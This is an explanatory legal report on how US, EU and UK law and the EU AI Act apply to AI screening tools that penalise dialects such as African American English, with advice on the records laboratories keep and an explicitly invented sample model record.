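California added to its rules on September 30, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, a revised version of a bill on automated discipline and firing. He had vetoed the earlier bill in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers people who already have jobs, so it would not help an applicant.

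If a model that scores a customer service worker's chats marks her down for AAE, her employer may not fire her based on the score alone under SB 947. If the employer relies mainly on the score, a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as her actual work, and the employer must tell her that it used the system. She can then ask which of her data the system used. The law also forbids using a system to infer an employee's race, but that provision might not apply here, because a model could lower her score for AAE without labeling anyone by race. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

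## European law: the Race Equality Directive and the AI Act

The Race Equality Directive (Council of the European Union, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, 2000) applies the same rule against unjustified unequal effects to a hiring screener, a school's essay grader and a benefits agency's chatbot. The EU's AI Act will also require companies to check some of these tools for bias, but lawmakers have postponed that duty until December 2027.

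### The reach of the Directive

A directive sets goals that member states' laws must achieve, so a claimant normally sues under national law. The Race Equality Directive prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of that origin. Indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage." Such a practice is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

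The Directive's prohibitions bind public bodies and private companies. They cover hiring, promotion, education, healthcare, social security and services open to the public. Someone who gets poor service from a benefits chatbot can therefore bring a claim based on its effects, which *Sandoval* rules out under Title VI. The Directive does not cover unequal treatment based on nationality, but it protects foreign citizens against ethnic discrimination.

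Member states may offer more protection than the Directive requires. Finland's Non-Discrimination Act, for example, lists language as a separate ground, so a claimant there could argue that a dialect is protected without connecting it to her ethnic origin.

### Language as a sign of ethnic origin

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits discrimination based on language, which it lists separately from race and ethnic origin. But the Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law, and no directive deals with private employers' language preferences, so a rejected applicant probably cannot win on the Charter alone. *Race, ethnicity, colour and membership of a national minority*, in the Handbook on European non-discrimination law, explains that EU law can still protect language insofar as it is inherently attached to race or ethnicity.

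The leading case on the meaning of ethnicity is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union described ethnic groups as marked in particular by common nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, had complained of discrimination. The power company had put the district's electricity meters on poles, six to seven meters up, where customers could not read them. In other districts it put them at a height of 1.7 meters.

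Nikolova was not Roma, but the Court held that the Directive protected her because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbors. By the same reasoning, someone who picked up a minority's way of speaking from school friends could challenge a tool that penalized it.

In *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017), the Court made it harder to use any single characteristic as evidence of ethnicity. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied for a car loan with his Danish-born partner. The lender asked only him for a passport or residence permit, because his driving license showed that he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court held that this was neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination. It reasoned that country of birth was only one possible factor in ethnic origin, and that the rule did not disadvantage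 a particular ethnic group because it applied to everyone born outside those countries.

The Court relaxed the second part of that reasoning in December 2025. Denmark had ordered cuts in public family housing in certain poor areas where more than half of the residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants." According to the Court's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a rule can discriminate by ethnic origin even if it affects several ethnic origins. One factor alone, such as nationality, still cannot establish that someone belongs to an ethnic group.

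In *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), de Vries and Ganty welcome the change but criticize what remains. They argue that people can face discrimination because others treat one feature, such as a surname, as a sign of ethnicity. This criticism also applies to dialect, because a single verb form may change a model's output.

In an indirect discrimination claim, a claimant can identify her ethnic group by its shared origins, religion and traditions, and then show that the employer's preference for the standard language disadvantages its members. Dialect does not have to define the group, because the preference is the neutral rule being challenged. An employer would answer that *Jyske Finans* also rejected an indirect claim. But Huskic relied only on his country of birth, while she would rely on several factors.

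### A regional dialect and a migrant variety

Bui and colleagues found that language models are biased against German dialects, including Bavarian. Bavarian speakers share a region and some traditions, but a court would probably see them as Germans from one part of the country rather than as an ethnic group. In 2010 a labor court in Stuttgart ruled against an East German woman whose job application was returned marked "Ossi," slang for an East German, because the court did not consider East Germans an ethnic group. In France, the National Assembly voted 98–3 in November 2020 to outlaw discrimination based on accent, which suggests that its members thought existing law left regional accents unprotected. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill.

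The Directive is more likely to protect speakers of North Frisian, another variety in the same study, because they have more in common than a way of speaking. Linguists usually treat North Frisian as a separate language, and Germany recognizes Frisians as a national minority.

A migrant community's variety should usually qualify. People of Turkish origin in Germany share several of the features listed in *CHEZ*, and a tool that marked down Turkish-influenced German would affect them much more than other applicants. In a related 2017 ruling, Germany's Federal Labor Court held that asking for native speakers of German can disadvantage people because of their ethnic origin.

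Kiezdeutsch, which draws on Turkish, Arabic and other languages, is a harder case because young people from many backgrounds speak it in mixed city neighborhoods. After *Jyske Finans*, an employer could have argued that penalizing Kiezdeutsch disadvantaged no particular ethnic group. The Court of Justice has now weakened that defense, but a claimant would still have to show that the penalty mainly affects people from ethnic minorities.

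### Proving a disadvantage without a fixed ratio

European law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *CHEZ*, the Court held that a disadvantage does not have to be serious or obvious. A practice only has to disadvantage far more people with the protected characteristic than without it, and the claimant does not have to prove intent. The Directive lets member states accept any kind of evidence, including statistics.

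Suppose a German employer uses a version of the hypothetical American screener that marks down a Turkish-influenced variety instead of AAE. With the same figures as before, 150 of the 500 applicants of Turkish origin write in that variety, and the ratio of the two groups' pass rates is 0.88.

An American court would probably focus on those pass rates and find the gap statistically significant, but a European court might find it too small. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89, and the Court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. British judges later found the gap sufficient but accepted the government's justification.

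The claimant could answer with *CHEZ*, where the Court looked at who lived in the districts with high meters and saw that most were Roma. It did not ask what share of all Roma customers lived there. If she defines the practice as the deduction for the variety, all 150 people who face it are of Turkish origin. The employer would reply that *Seymour-Smith* requires a comparison of all the applicants in each group. But that older case applied a "considerably smaller percentage" test, wording that the Directive does not contain, so the claimant has a reasonable argument.

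A European claimant may have a better chance than an American one when the employer has too few applicants for a significance test. She could use a paired test to show that the tool penalizes the variety, and a linguist could give evidence about who speaks it. She may need such evidence even against an employer with many applicants, because European employers often do not record applicants' ethnic origin, information that EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

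Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the Directive requires the employer to prove that it did not discriminate. An employer's refusal to disclose information can help establish that presumption. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company twice rejected without an interview, asked whom the company had hired. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to this information, but that national courts could consider the company's refusal to tell her when deciding whether to presume discrimination, though she still lost her case in Germany.

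An older equal-pay case, *Danfoss* (1989), may help applicants more when the model is opaque. The Court held that if a pay system is impossible to understand and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. An applicant could argue that an employer who cannot explain its tool's scores should bear the same burden. But *Danfoss* required a comparison of average pay across a fairly large number of workers, so opacity alone would not shift the burden.

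### Justification and repair

The power company in *CHEZ* argued that mounting its meters high up prevented theft and tampering. The Court accepted these aims but held that the company had to prove the extent of the problem and could not simply call it "common knowledge." The company also had to show that milder measures would not work. Other electricity companies had reportedly moved their meters back to a normal height and used other methods. Even if no alternative existed, the national court had to decide whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the benefit.

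This makes the warehouse employer's position weaker than in the United States. The employer would need evidence that people who write standard German pack more carefully. It would also have to show that no less harmful method would work, whereas under Title VII the plaintiff must propose an alternative. A publisher hiring copy editors should still be able to justify testing applicants' standard German.

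Employers can defend language requirements that fit the job. In 2010 Germany's Federal Labor Court let a manufacturer require a production worker to read German because he had to follow written instructions. That ruling would support a reading test for a warehouse job, but not lowering an applicant's score for using dialect to describe past jobs.

Fixing the screener is also less risky in Europe. The Directive lets member states allow measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, and it has no equivalent of Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores. An employer that automatically favored minority applicants could still face a claim from other applicants, but removing the dialect deduction for everyone should carry little risk.

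However, the claimant may have fewer companies to sue. In 2014 the Federal Labor Court held that a rejected applicant could claim compensation under Germany's equal treatment act only from the employer, not from the recruitment firm it had used. That ruling would be a serious obstacle to a German version of Mobley's suit against a software vendor.

### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates tools before they harm anyone. It places the strictest duties on uses it classifies as high-risk. High-risk uses in employment include filtering applications, evaluating candidates and deciding on promotions. In education, they include deciding admissions and grading pupils' work. Public benefits systems count as high-risk if they help decide whether someone is eligible, so a chatbot that only answers questions about coverage probably does not.

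The act exempts some tools that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, so a vendor should fail if it claims the exemption on the grounds that its ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision. The European Commission had issued draft guidelines on the high-risk categories by July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

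Under the AI Act, the provider, meaning the company that puts a high-risk tool on the market, must examine the tool's training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must represent the people on whom employers will use the tool. Because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, a regulator could argue that the duty to address bias covers a penalty on Bavarian even if the Race Equality Directive does not.

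The AI Act does not require a test for dialect bias or set a maximum gap between dialects, and a review of the data could miss a penalty. The preference data that Kou and colleagues examined contained little AAE, so a vendor that searched similar data for hostile examples would find almost nothing. To detect a penalty, the vendor would need to run texts matched across dialects through the finished tool.

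Companies often avoid collecting ethnic data because of privacy law. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to widen an exception. Vendors, employers and laboratories may now use such data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary, but they must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterward.

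A company should start with a paired test, which needs no ethnic data, and use the exception only to measure selection rates. Under the amendment, the exception allows laboratories to use ethnic data but does not oblige them to look for bias.

### What makers of general-purpose models must do

The AI Act applies to companies that supply AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, according to the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A laboratory that supplies a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but it does not have to test the model for dialect bias.

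Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks," which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. A dialect penalty that spread through hundreds of hiring tools might qualify. But the EU's 2025 code of practice for these models lists only four risks to be assessed in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. A laboratory that follows the code is therefore unlikely to prioritize dialect bias.

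When a vendor builds the laboratory's model into a high-risk tool, the laboratory has a more specific duty. The two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the act. The 2026 amendment expressly includes suppliers of AI models and adds fines for breaking this duty. The exemption for some free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A vendor could use the provision to ask how the laboratory chose its preference data or to request access to test the model on dialect.

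| Company | Main duties relevant to a dialect penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | August 2, 2025 |
| Laboratory whose model is part of a hiring tool | Agree in writing to give the vendor the information and access it needs | December 2, 2027 |
| Vendor of the hiring tool | Examine data for bias, correct it, and design the tool for human oversight | December 2, 2027 |
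| Employer | Follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants about it | December 2, 2027 |

An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the vendor's duties. The laboratory that made the chatbot must then help the employer by disclosing known limitations and allowing tests, unless the laboratory had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A laboratory can therefore avoid this duty through its terms of use, much as it can under Colorado's act. A laboratory that sells its own hiring tool has the vendor's duties from the start.

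### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because technical standards were late, and the European Parliament and Council approved one in July 2026. The duties for hiring, education and benefits tools now apply from December 2, 2027. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place. Providers of models already on the market when those duties began have two extra years to comply, until August 2, 2027.

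If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Replacing the language model inside a screening tool could count as a significant change, and vendors replace models often, so the exemption may not last long for tools that use one. Tools intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if they have not changed.

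Until then, a claimant has to rely mainly on discrimination law. Even afterward, the AI Act will not compensate her for a lost job, though it may help her get evidence. Under the amended act, a public body that enforces equality law can ask the AI regulator for a company's compliance documents, and the regulator can demand them from the vendor or employer. A vendor that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

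### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply to tools sold and used only in Britain. The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, prohibits indirect race discrimination in terms close to the Directive's. It defines race to include color, nationality, and ethnic or national origins.

In *Mandla v. Dowell-Lee* (1983), a headmaster had refused to admit a Sikh boy who would not remove his turban and cut his hair. The House of Lords held that an ethnic group must have a long shared history and its own cultural tradition, and that a common language is relevant but not essential. Sikhs met this test, so the school had discriminated.

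Language alone does not create an ethnic group. In *Gwynedd County Council v. Jones* (1986), two Welsh women did not get jobs at a home for the elderly because they did not speak Welsh. The Employment Appeal Tribunal refused to treat Welsh people who spoke the language and those who did not as separate ethnic groups. A claim of ethnic discrimination based on a Newcastle or Liverpool dialect would probably fail for a similar reason. But a Black applicant who writes in Caribbean-influenced English could argue that penalizing it disadvantages people of her ethnic origin.

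Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal has also held, in *Carozzi v. University of Hertfordshire* (2024), that remarks about a Brazilian employee's accent can be related to race, since an accent may be an important part of someone's national or ethnic identity. That was a harassment claim about speech, so it supports a claim about written dialect only by analogy. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's employment code comes closer to the warehouse example, stating that a store may be able to justify requiring excellent spoken English from staff who serve customers, but is less likely to justify it for stockroom workers.

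*Essop v. Home Office* (2017) may be the most useful British decision for someone challenging an opaque model. Home Office staff had to pass a skills test before they could seek promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap. An applicant who has a screening model's results broken down by ethnic group could therefore bring a claim without first proving that the model penalizes her dialect. British employers often collect ethnic data on applicants, so such results are more likely to exist in Britain than in much of the EU.

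## The records a laboratory should keep

Data broken down by race can show that a screening tool disadvantages a group, but the records that would explain why are usually held by the laboratory that tuned the model. Employment law places most record-keeping duties on employers. The few duties that bind laboratories cover training data in general terms and don't mention dialect or annotators' backgrounds. Keeping records detailed enough to settle a dispute over dialect would therefore be largely voluntary, and those records could help a plaintiff as easily as they help the laboratory.

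### Duties on employers and duties on laboratories

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period | Does it bind a laboratory? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule on hiring records | Applications, test answers and other hiring records | One year, or two for public employers and colleges | Only as an employer | In force |
| Uniform Guidelines | A selection procedure's impact by race, sex and ethnicity | Two years after an adverse impact ends | Only as an employer | Probably in force, but the EEOC plans to end it |
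| EEO-1 report | Yearly count of employees by job, sex and race | Filed yearly | Only as an employer | The EEOC has proposed ending it |
| California civil rights regulations | Hiring records, including data from automated tools | Four years | Only as an employer or an employer's agent | In force |
| California AB 2013 | Public summary of training data | None | Yes | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Description of a tool's training data, uses and limitations | Plan on at least three years | Only if it makes a decision tool or a component marketed for one | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
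| AI Act, Annex IV | Technical documentation of a high-risk tool | Ten years | Only if it provides the tool | Applies from December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Annexes XI and XII | Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | Ten years under the code of practice | Yes, except for some open models | In force for new models |

The one-year federal period runs from the date of the record or of the hiring decision, whichever is later, according to *Preservation of records made or kept* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the rule. Once someone files a charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends, including the test papers of everyone who applied for the same job, according to the copy on the legal site FindLaw. An employer facing an AAE speaker's charge should therefore keep every applicant's scored answers, because the speaker's lawyers will need to compare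 them.

This rule covers only records that an employer has made or kept. If nobody noted which version of the model scored an answer, the employer has no record of the version to preserve. The scores may exist only on the vendor's servers, so the employer's contract should require the vendor to keep them.

The Uniform Guidelines go further and call for figures from employers. For each job, an employer should have information on adverse impact and, where there is an impact, evidence that the selection procedure is valid, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016). Employers with fewer than 100 workers can keep simpler records.

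On June 24, 2026, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork renewed its approval of these duties until June 30, 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. Shortly afterward, by early July, the EEOC's agenda listed a proposal to end them. The proposal has to go through public comment and does not appear to have become final by early December. The National Law Review mentions an approval that the government posted in June and corrected within days, but does not identify it. An employer should therefore check the renewal before relying on the 2029 date.

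The EEO-1 proposal is further along. The EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the EEO-1 report, which companies with at least 100 employees have had to file since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The EEOC argues that the demographic data may encourage employers to balance their workforces by race and that collecting it may be unconstitutional. It would still request such data when investigating a particular charge, and most duties to preserve hiring records would not change. Public comment closed on August 24, but employers should treat the report as required until a final rule takes effect.

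A claimant who speaks African American English would lose little if the EEO-1 report ended, because it covers neither job applicants nor a laboratory's annotators employed by a contractor.

California's four-year retention rule covers data that an automated tool uses or produces, and data used to customize a tool for a particular employer. A laboratory that tunes a model to one employer's hiring criteria may therefore hold records that the employer needs to keep. AB 2013, another California statute, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including fine-tuning data and the types of labels used. A laboratory can comply by stating that annotators ranked pairs of answers, without describing the annotators.

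Colorado's original AI act would have required deployers to keep impact assessments for at least three years after they stopped using a tool. A developer covered by the replacement act should plan to keep its records for at least that long and check the attorney general's final rules.

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a laboratory to keep a dialect record. It requires the laboratory to document how it obtained and selected its data, its main design choices and the reasons for them, and its "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable." A laboratory that never looked for dialect bias could say it had none of these methods for dialect. Annex XII covers the information that laboratories give to companies building on their models. Free and open-source models are exempt from both annexes unless they pose systemic risk.

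Annex IV will require a vendor to describe its labeling procedures and the measures it used to check for "potentially discriminatory impacts," and to keep dated and signed test reports. The vendor may need the laboratory's records to do so.

### Annotators and preference data

A laboratory's file should start with who chose between the model's answers and what instructions they had. These records help a court decide whether a penalty on a language variety was intentional. An instruction to prefer "professional" English, for example, would look more like a neutral rule with unequal effects than intentional discrimination. The laboratory should keep every version of the instructions and the tests it used to accept or reject annotators. If a language model made some of the choices, the file should name the model and include its prompt.

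The laboratory should also record how many annotators speak or understand each variety, using voluntary answers and reporting only totals. If it wants annotators who understand AAE, it can test their comprehension, for example with the stressed "bin" from Rickford's experiment. Recruiting by race instead would be less accurate and would risk a claim under Section 1981, which covers contracts with freelancers as well as employees.

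The file should then give the share of preference pairs that contain each language variety, counting prompts, chosen answers and rejected answers separately. These figures are relevant to causation, because a claimant may have to show that the penalty came from the laboratory's tuning and not from the vendor's instructions. If African American English appeared mostly in rejected answers, that would support the claimant's case.

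A laboratory can't rule out a dialect penalty just because few of its preference prompts contain dialect. In Tülu 3, one of the open models that Kou and colleagues tested, only 0.64% of the preference prompts triggered their dialect detectors, yet preference tuning favored an AAE reply less for AAE users than for SAE users. Detectors also produce many false positives, so people who know the variety should check a sample, and the laboratory should record how many examples they confirmed.

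### Tests of the model

Differences in reward scores between paired texts help show whether a particular practice causes a disparity. The laboratory should have speakers of African American English (AAE) write answers and matching versions in Standard American English, then record the score gap for each variety, task and model version. A single average would hide the reversals that Yang found between tasks. The laboratory should also record whether the dialect was in the prompt or the reply, how many different texts it tested and how uncertain each result is. It should include results that favor AAE, because a one-sided file would not persuade a court.

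The laboratory should run the same test on the tuned model, since a reward model's bias does not always carry over. It should also keep copies of the model from before and after each training stage. Kou and colleagues argue that auditors need to examine the training update as well as the replies, and their own examination was possible only because developers had released such copies. Storage costs little, since an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up about 16 gigabytes.

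Selection rates show how much a score gap matters to applicants. A laboratory can estimate these rates by dialect by running its test answers through a simulated screen at several cutoffs. It should do this for any use it can foresee, including hiring if it knows that vendors build hiring tools on its model. It usually cannot calculate rates by race because employers hold the data on applicants' race, but it can ask customers for totals by race. Those totals help show whether Black applicants as a group pass less often, which a plaintiff must prove in a disparate-impact claim on their behalf.

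None of the rules in the table requires the maker of a general-purpose model to run these tests, but Annex XI would require a laboratory that does run them to describe its method for detecting bias.

### Decisions, customers and complaints

A record of the alternatives considered helps show whether a less discriminatory tool was available. It should list each candidate's dialect gap, accuracy and cost, and explain the choice. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer that is shown a procedure with less adverse impact and substantial evidence of validity should investigate it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Information on impact*, 2024). An employer cannot investigate or refuse a version it does not know about, so the laboratory should tell customers when a version with a smaller dialect gap exists.

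For each mitigation, the file should record what changed, when and why, because the reason could decide a challenge by white applicants. A reason written before the retraining is better evidence than one that lawyers supply after a complaint.

A laboratory's limits on how customers may use its model matter when companies dispute who is responsible. The laboratory should keep each version of its usage policy, proof that customers received it, and records of any action it took against violations. Annexes XI and XII of the EU AI Act require documentation of the acceptable-use policy, but not of its enforcement.

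The laboratory should log complaints because they show what it knew and when, which can decide a claim that it aided an employer's discrimination. Each entry should give the date, the model version, whether staff could reproduce the problem, what they changed and which customers they told.

### A sample record

The following record is for Heron 8B, an invented model that vendors use to score job applicants' written answers. Version 2.1 replaced version 2.0 on September 1, 2026.

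| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Annotators | 240 people hired through one contractor. Of the 180 who answered a voluntary question, nine speak AAE. In total, 31 passed an AAE comprehension test. From June 8, the instructions told annotators not to prefer an answer for its dialect. |
| Preference data | 300,000 pairs. Software flagged AAE in 2,400 prompts (0.8%). AAE speakers checked 200 of these and confirmed 50, which suggests about 600 genuine prompts (0.2%). |
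| Paired reward gap | 400 human-written answers to interview questions, each in AAE and SAE. SAE scored higher by 0.31 points in version 2.0 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.40) and by 0.08 in version 2.1 (−0.01 to 0.17). |
| Selection rates by variety | At a cutoff that passes 200 of the 400 SAE answers, 156 AAE answers pass in version 2.0 and 190 in version 2.1. |
| Selection rates by race | One customer, using version 2.0, passed 46% of 1,200 Black applicants and 50% of 3,000 white applicants. No results yet for version 2.1. |
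| Alternatives | Keeping version 2.0: 71% agreement with expert graders. Retraining: 71%. Converting answers to SAE before scoring: 68%, with the meaning changed in 14 of 400 answers. The laboratory chose retraining. |
| Mitigation and reason | Added 6,000 matched AAE and SAE pairs on July 14. Reason recorded on July 1: the same answer should receive the same score in either dialect. |
| Use limits | Told 230 hiring customers not to reject applicants on the score alone and to test the model on their own questions. 212 confirmed receipt. |
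| Complaints | Three since release. Staff reproduced one, in which the model misread the stressed "been." Fixed on October 20; customers told on October 22. |

The retraining appears to have helped, but the record does not prove that the gap is gone, because the interval for version 2.1 includes gaps of up to 0.17 points. The laboratory should test more answers and other tasks before telling customers that the model treats the dialects equally.

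Dialect may not explain the whole racial gap in the customer's results. The impact ratio is 0.92, and the gap is statistically significant. In version 2.0, AAE answers passed at 78% of the rate of SAE answers. That penalty could account for the whole gap only if about 36% of the customer's Black applicants wrote in AAE. If AAE speakers read a sample of the answers and find that far fewer did, the laboratory and the customer should look for another cause.

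### What system cards disclose

Laboratories publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 says that the company uses workers from data platforms for tasks such as choosing between answers, and that it expects those platforms to pay fairly. The card does not describe the workers' language backgrounds. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reports results in several languages but does not compare varieties of English.

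Both cards include results from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A typical question describes two people from different social groups and asks which one did something, without giving enough information to answer. Because the questions name or signal the groups, they test for what Hofmann and colleagues call overt prejudice. A good score is therefore little evidence that a model treats dialects alike.

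A lawyer assessing a claim about African American English (AAE) would also want the annotators' instructions, the share of AAE in the preference data and a comparison of matched texts, none of which appear in either card. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o included a similar comparison for speech, covering the model's performance on English voices from a range of countries. Later cards may contain more, so anyone disputing a 2026 model's decision should read the card for that version.

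Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to publish the languages each new model supports, its intended uses and restrictions on its use. A laboratory can meet the language requirement by listing "English." Outsiders learn much more when a laboratory releases its preference data. Ai2 did this for OLMo and Tülu, so Kou and colleagues could count the dialect prompts in the data.

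### The risk of creating evidence

A laboratory's lawyers may object that this file would give plaintiffs the proof they usually lack. Even a plaintiff who sues only the employer can subpoena the laboratory's documents. She could find a less discriminatory model in the list of alternatives, and could use the complaints to show that the laboratory knew an employer was breaking the law.

The objection is strongest for claims that depend on knowledge or intent. Disparate-impact claims require neither, and Title VII does not allow punitive damages for disparate impact alone. But a record showing that the laboratory found a large gap and did nothing would look bad in any case, and it could support a state claim for aiding discrimination.

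Attorney-client privilege can protect some of these records. The National Law Review advises employers to have lawyers direct their analysis of workforce data, and the magistrate judge in *Mobley* protected Workday's bias tests on that basis. But under the Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still seek the annotators' instructions, the preference data and the model's scores. Engineers cannot make a routine test privileged by copying a lawyer on the results.

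A laboratory generally cannot tell a jury that it tested for dialect bias while withholding its methods and results from the other side. Privilege is also poorly suited to documents that the AI Act requires a company to give to regulators or customers.

A laboratory may decide not to create records that no law requires, but destroying existing ones is riskier. Once a laboratory expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. If it loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the laboratory meant to deprive the other side of those records, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the laboratory, or decide the case against it.

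In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, bank employees deleted emails after a saleswoman complained of sex discrimination. The judge allowed the jury to infer that the emails would have hurt the bank, and in 2005 the jury awarded her about $29 million. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), the Second Circuit held that a similar inference could be drawn against a school district that destroyed hiring records, because a federal regulation had required the district to keep them. The National Law Review warns that the end of a duty to keep records does not give employers permission to purge the records they already hold.

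Good records also help defendants. Berkshire Associates' *EEOC's UGESP Recordkeeping Requirements Extended Through 2029* quotes the EEOC telling the White House that employers use the records required by the Uniform Guidelines "in defending against allegations of employment discrimination." If a claim relies on a published audit, a laboratory could respond with results for the version the employer actually used. Its customers may need the same results, because an employer has to prove business necessity and cannot examine the model's training.

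Records of dialect testing help a laboratory that acts on the results. A laboratory that does not intend to fix a dialect penalty is legally safer not testing for one, and Colorado's act adds to the incentive not to test by requiring developers to disclose only the limitations they know about. For a laboratory that does intend to act, the practical course is to keep the test results and the reasons for each change as ordinary business records, and to ask its lawyers for a separate, privileged opinion on whether the results create liability. It should set a retention schedule before any dispute arises and suspend deletion when it expects one.
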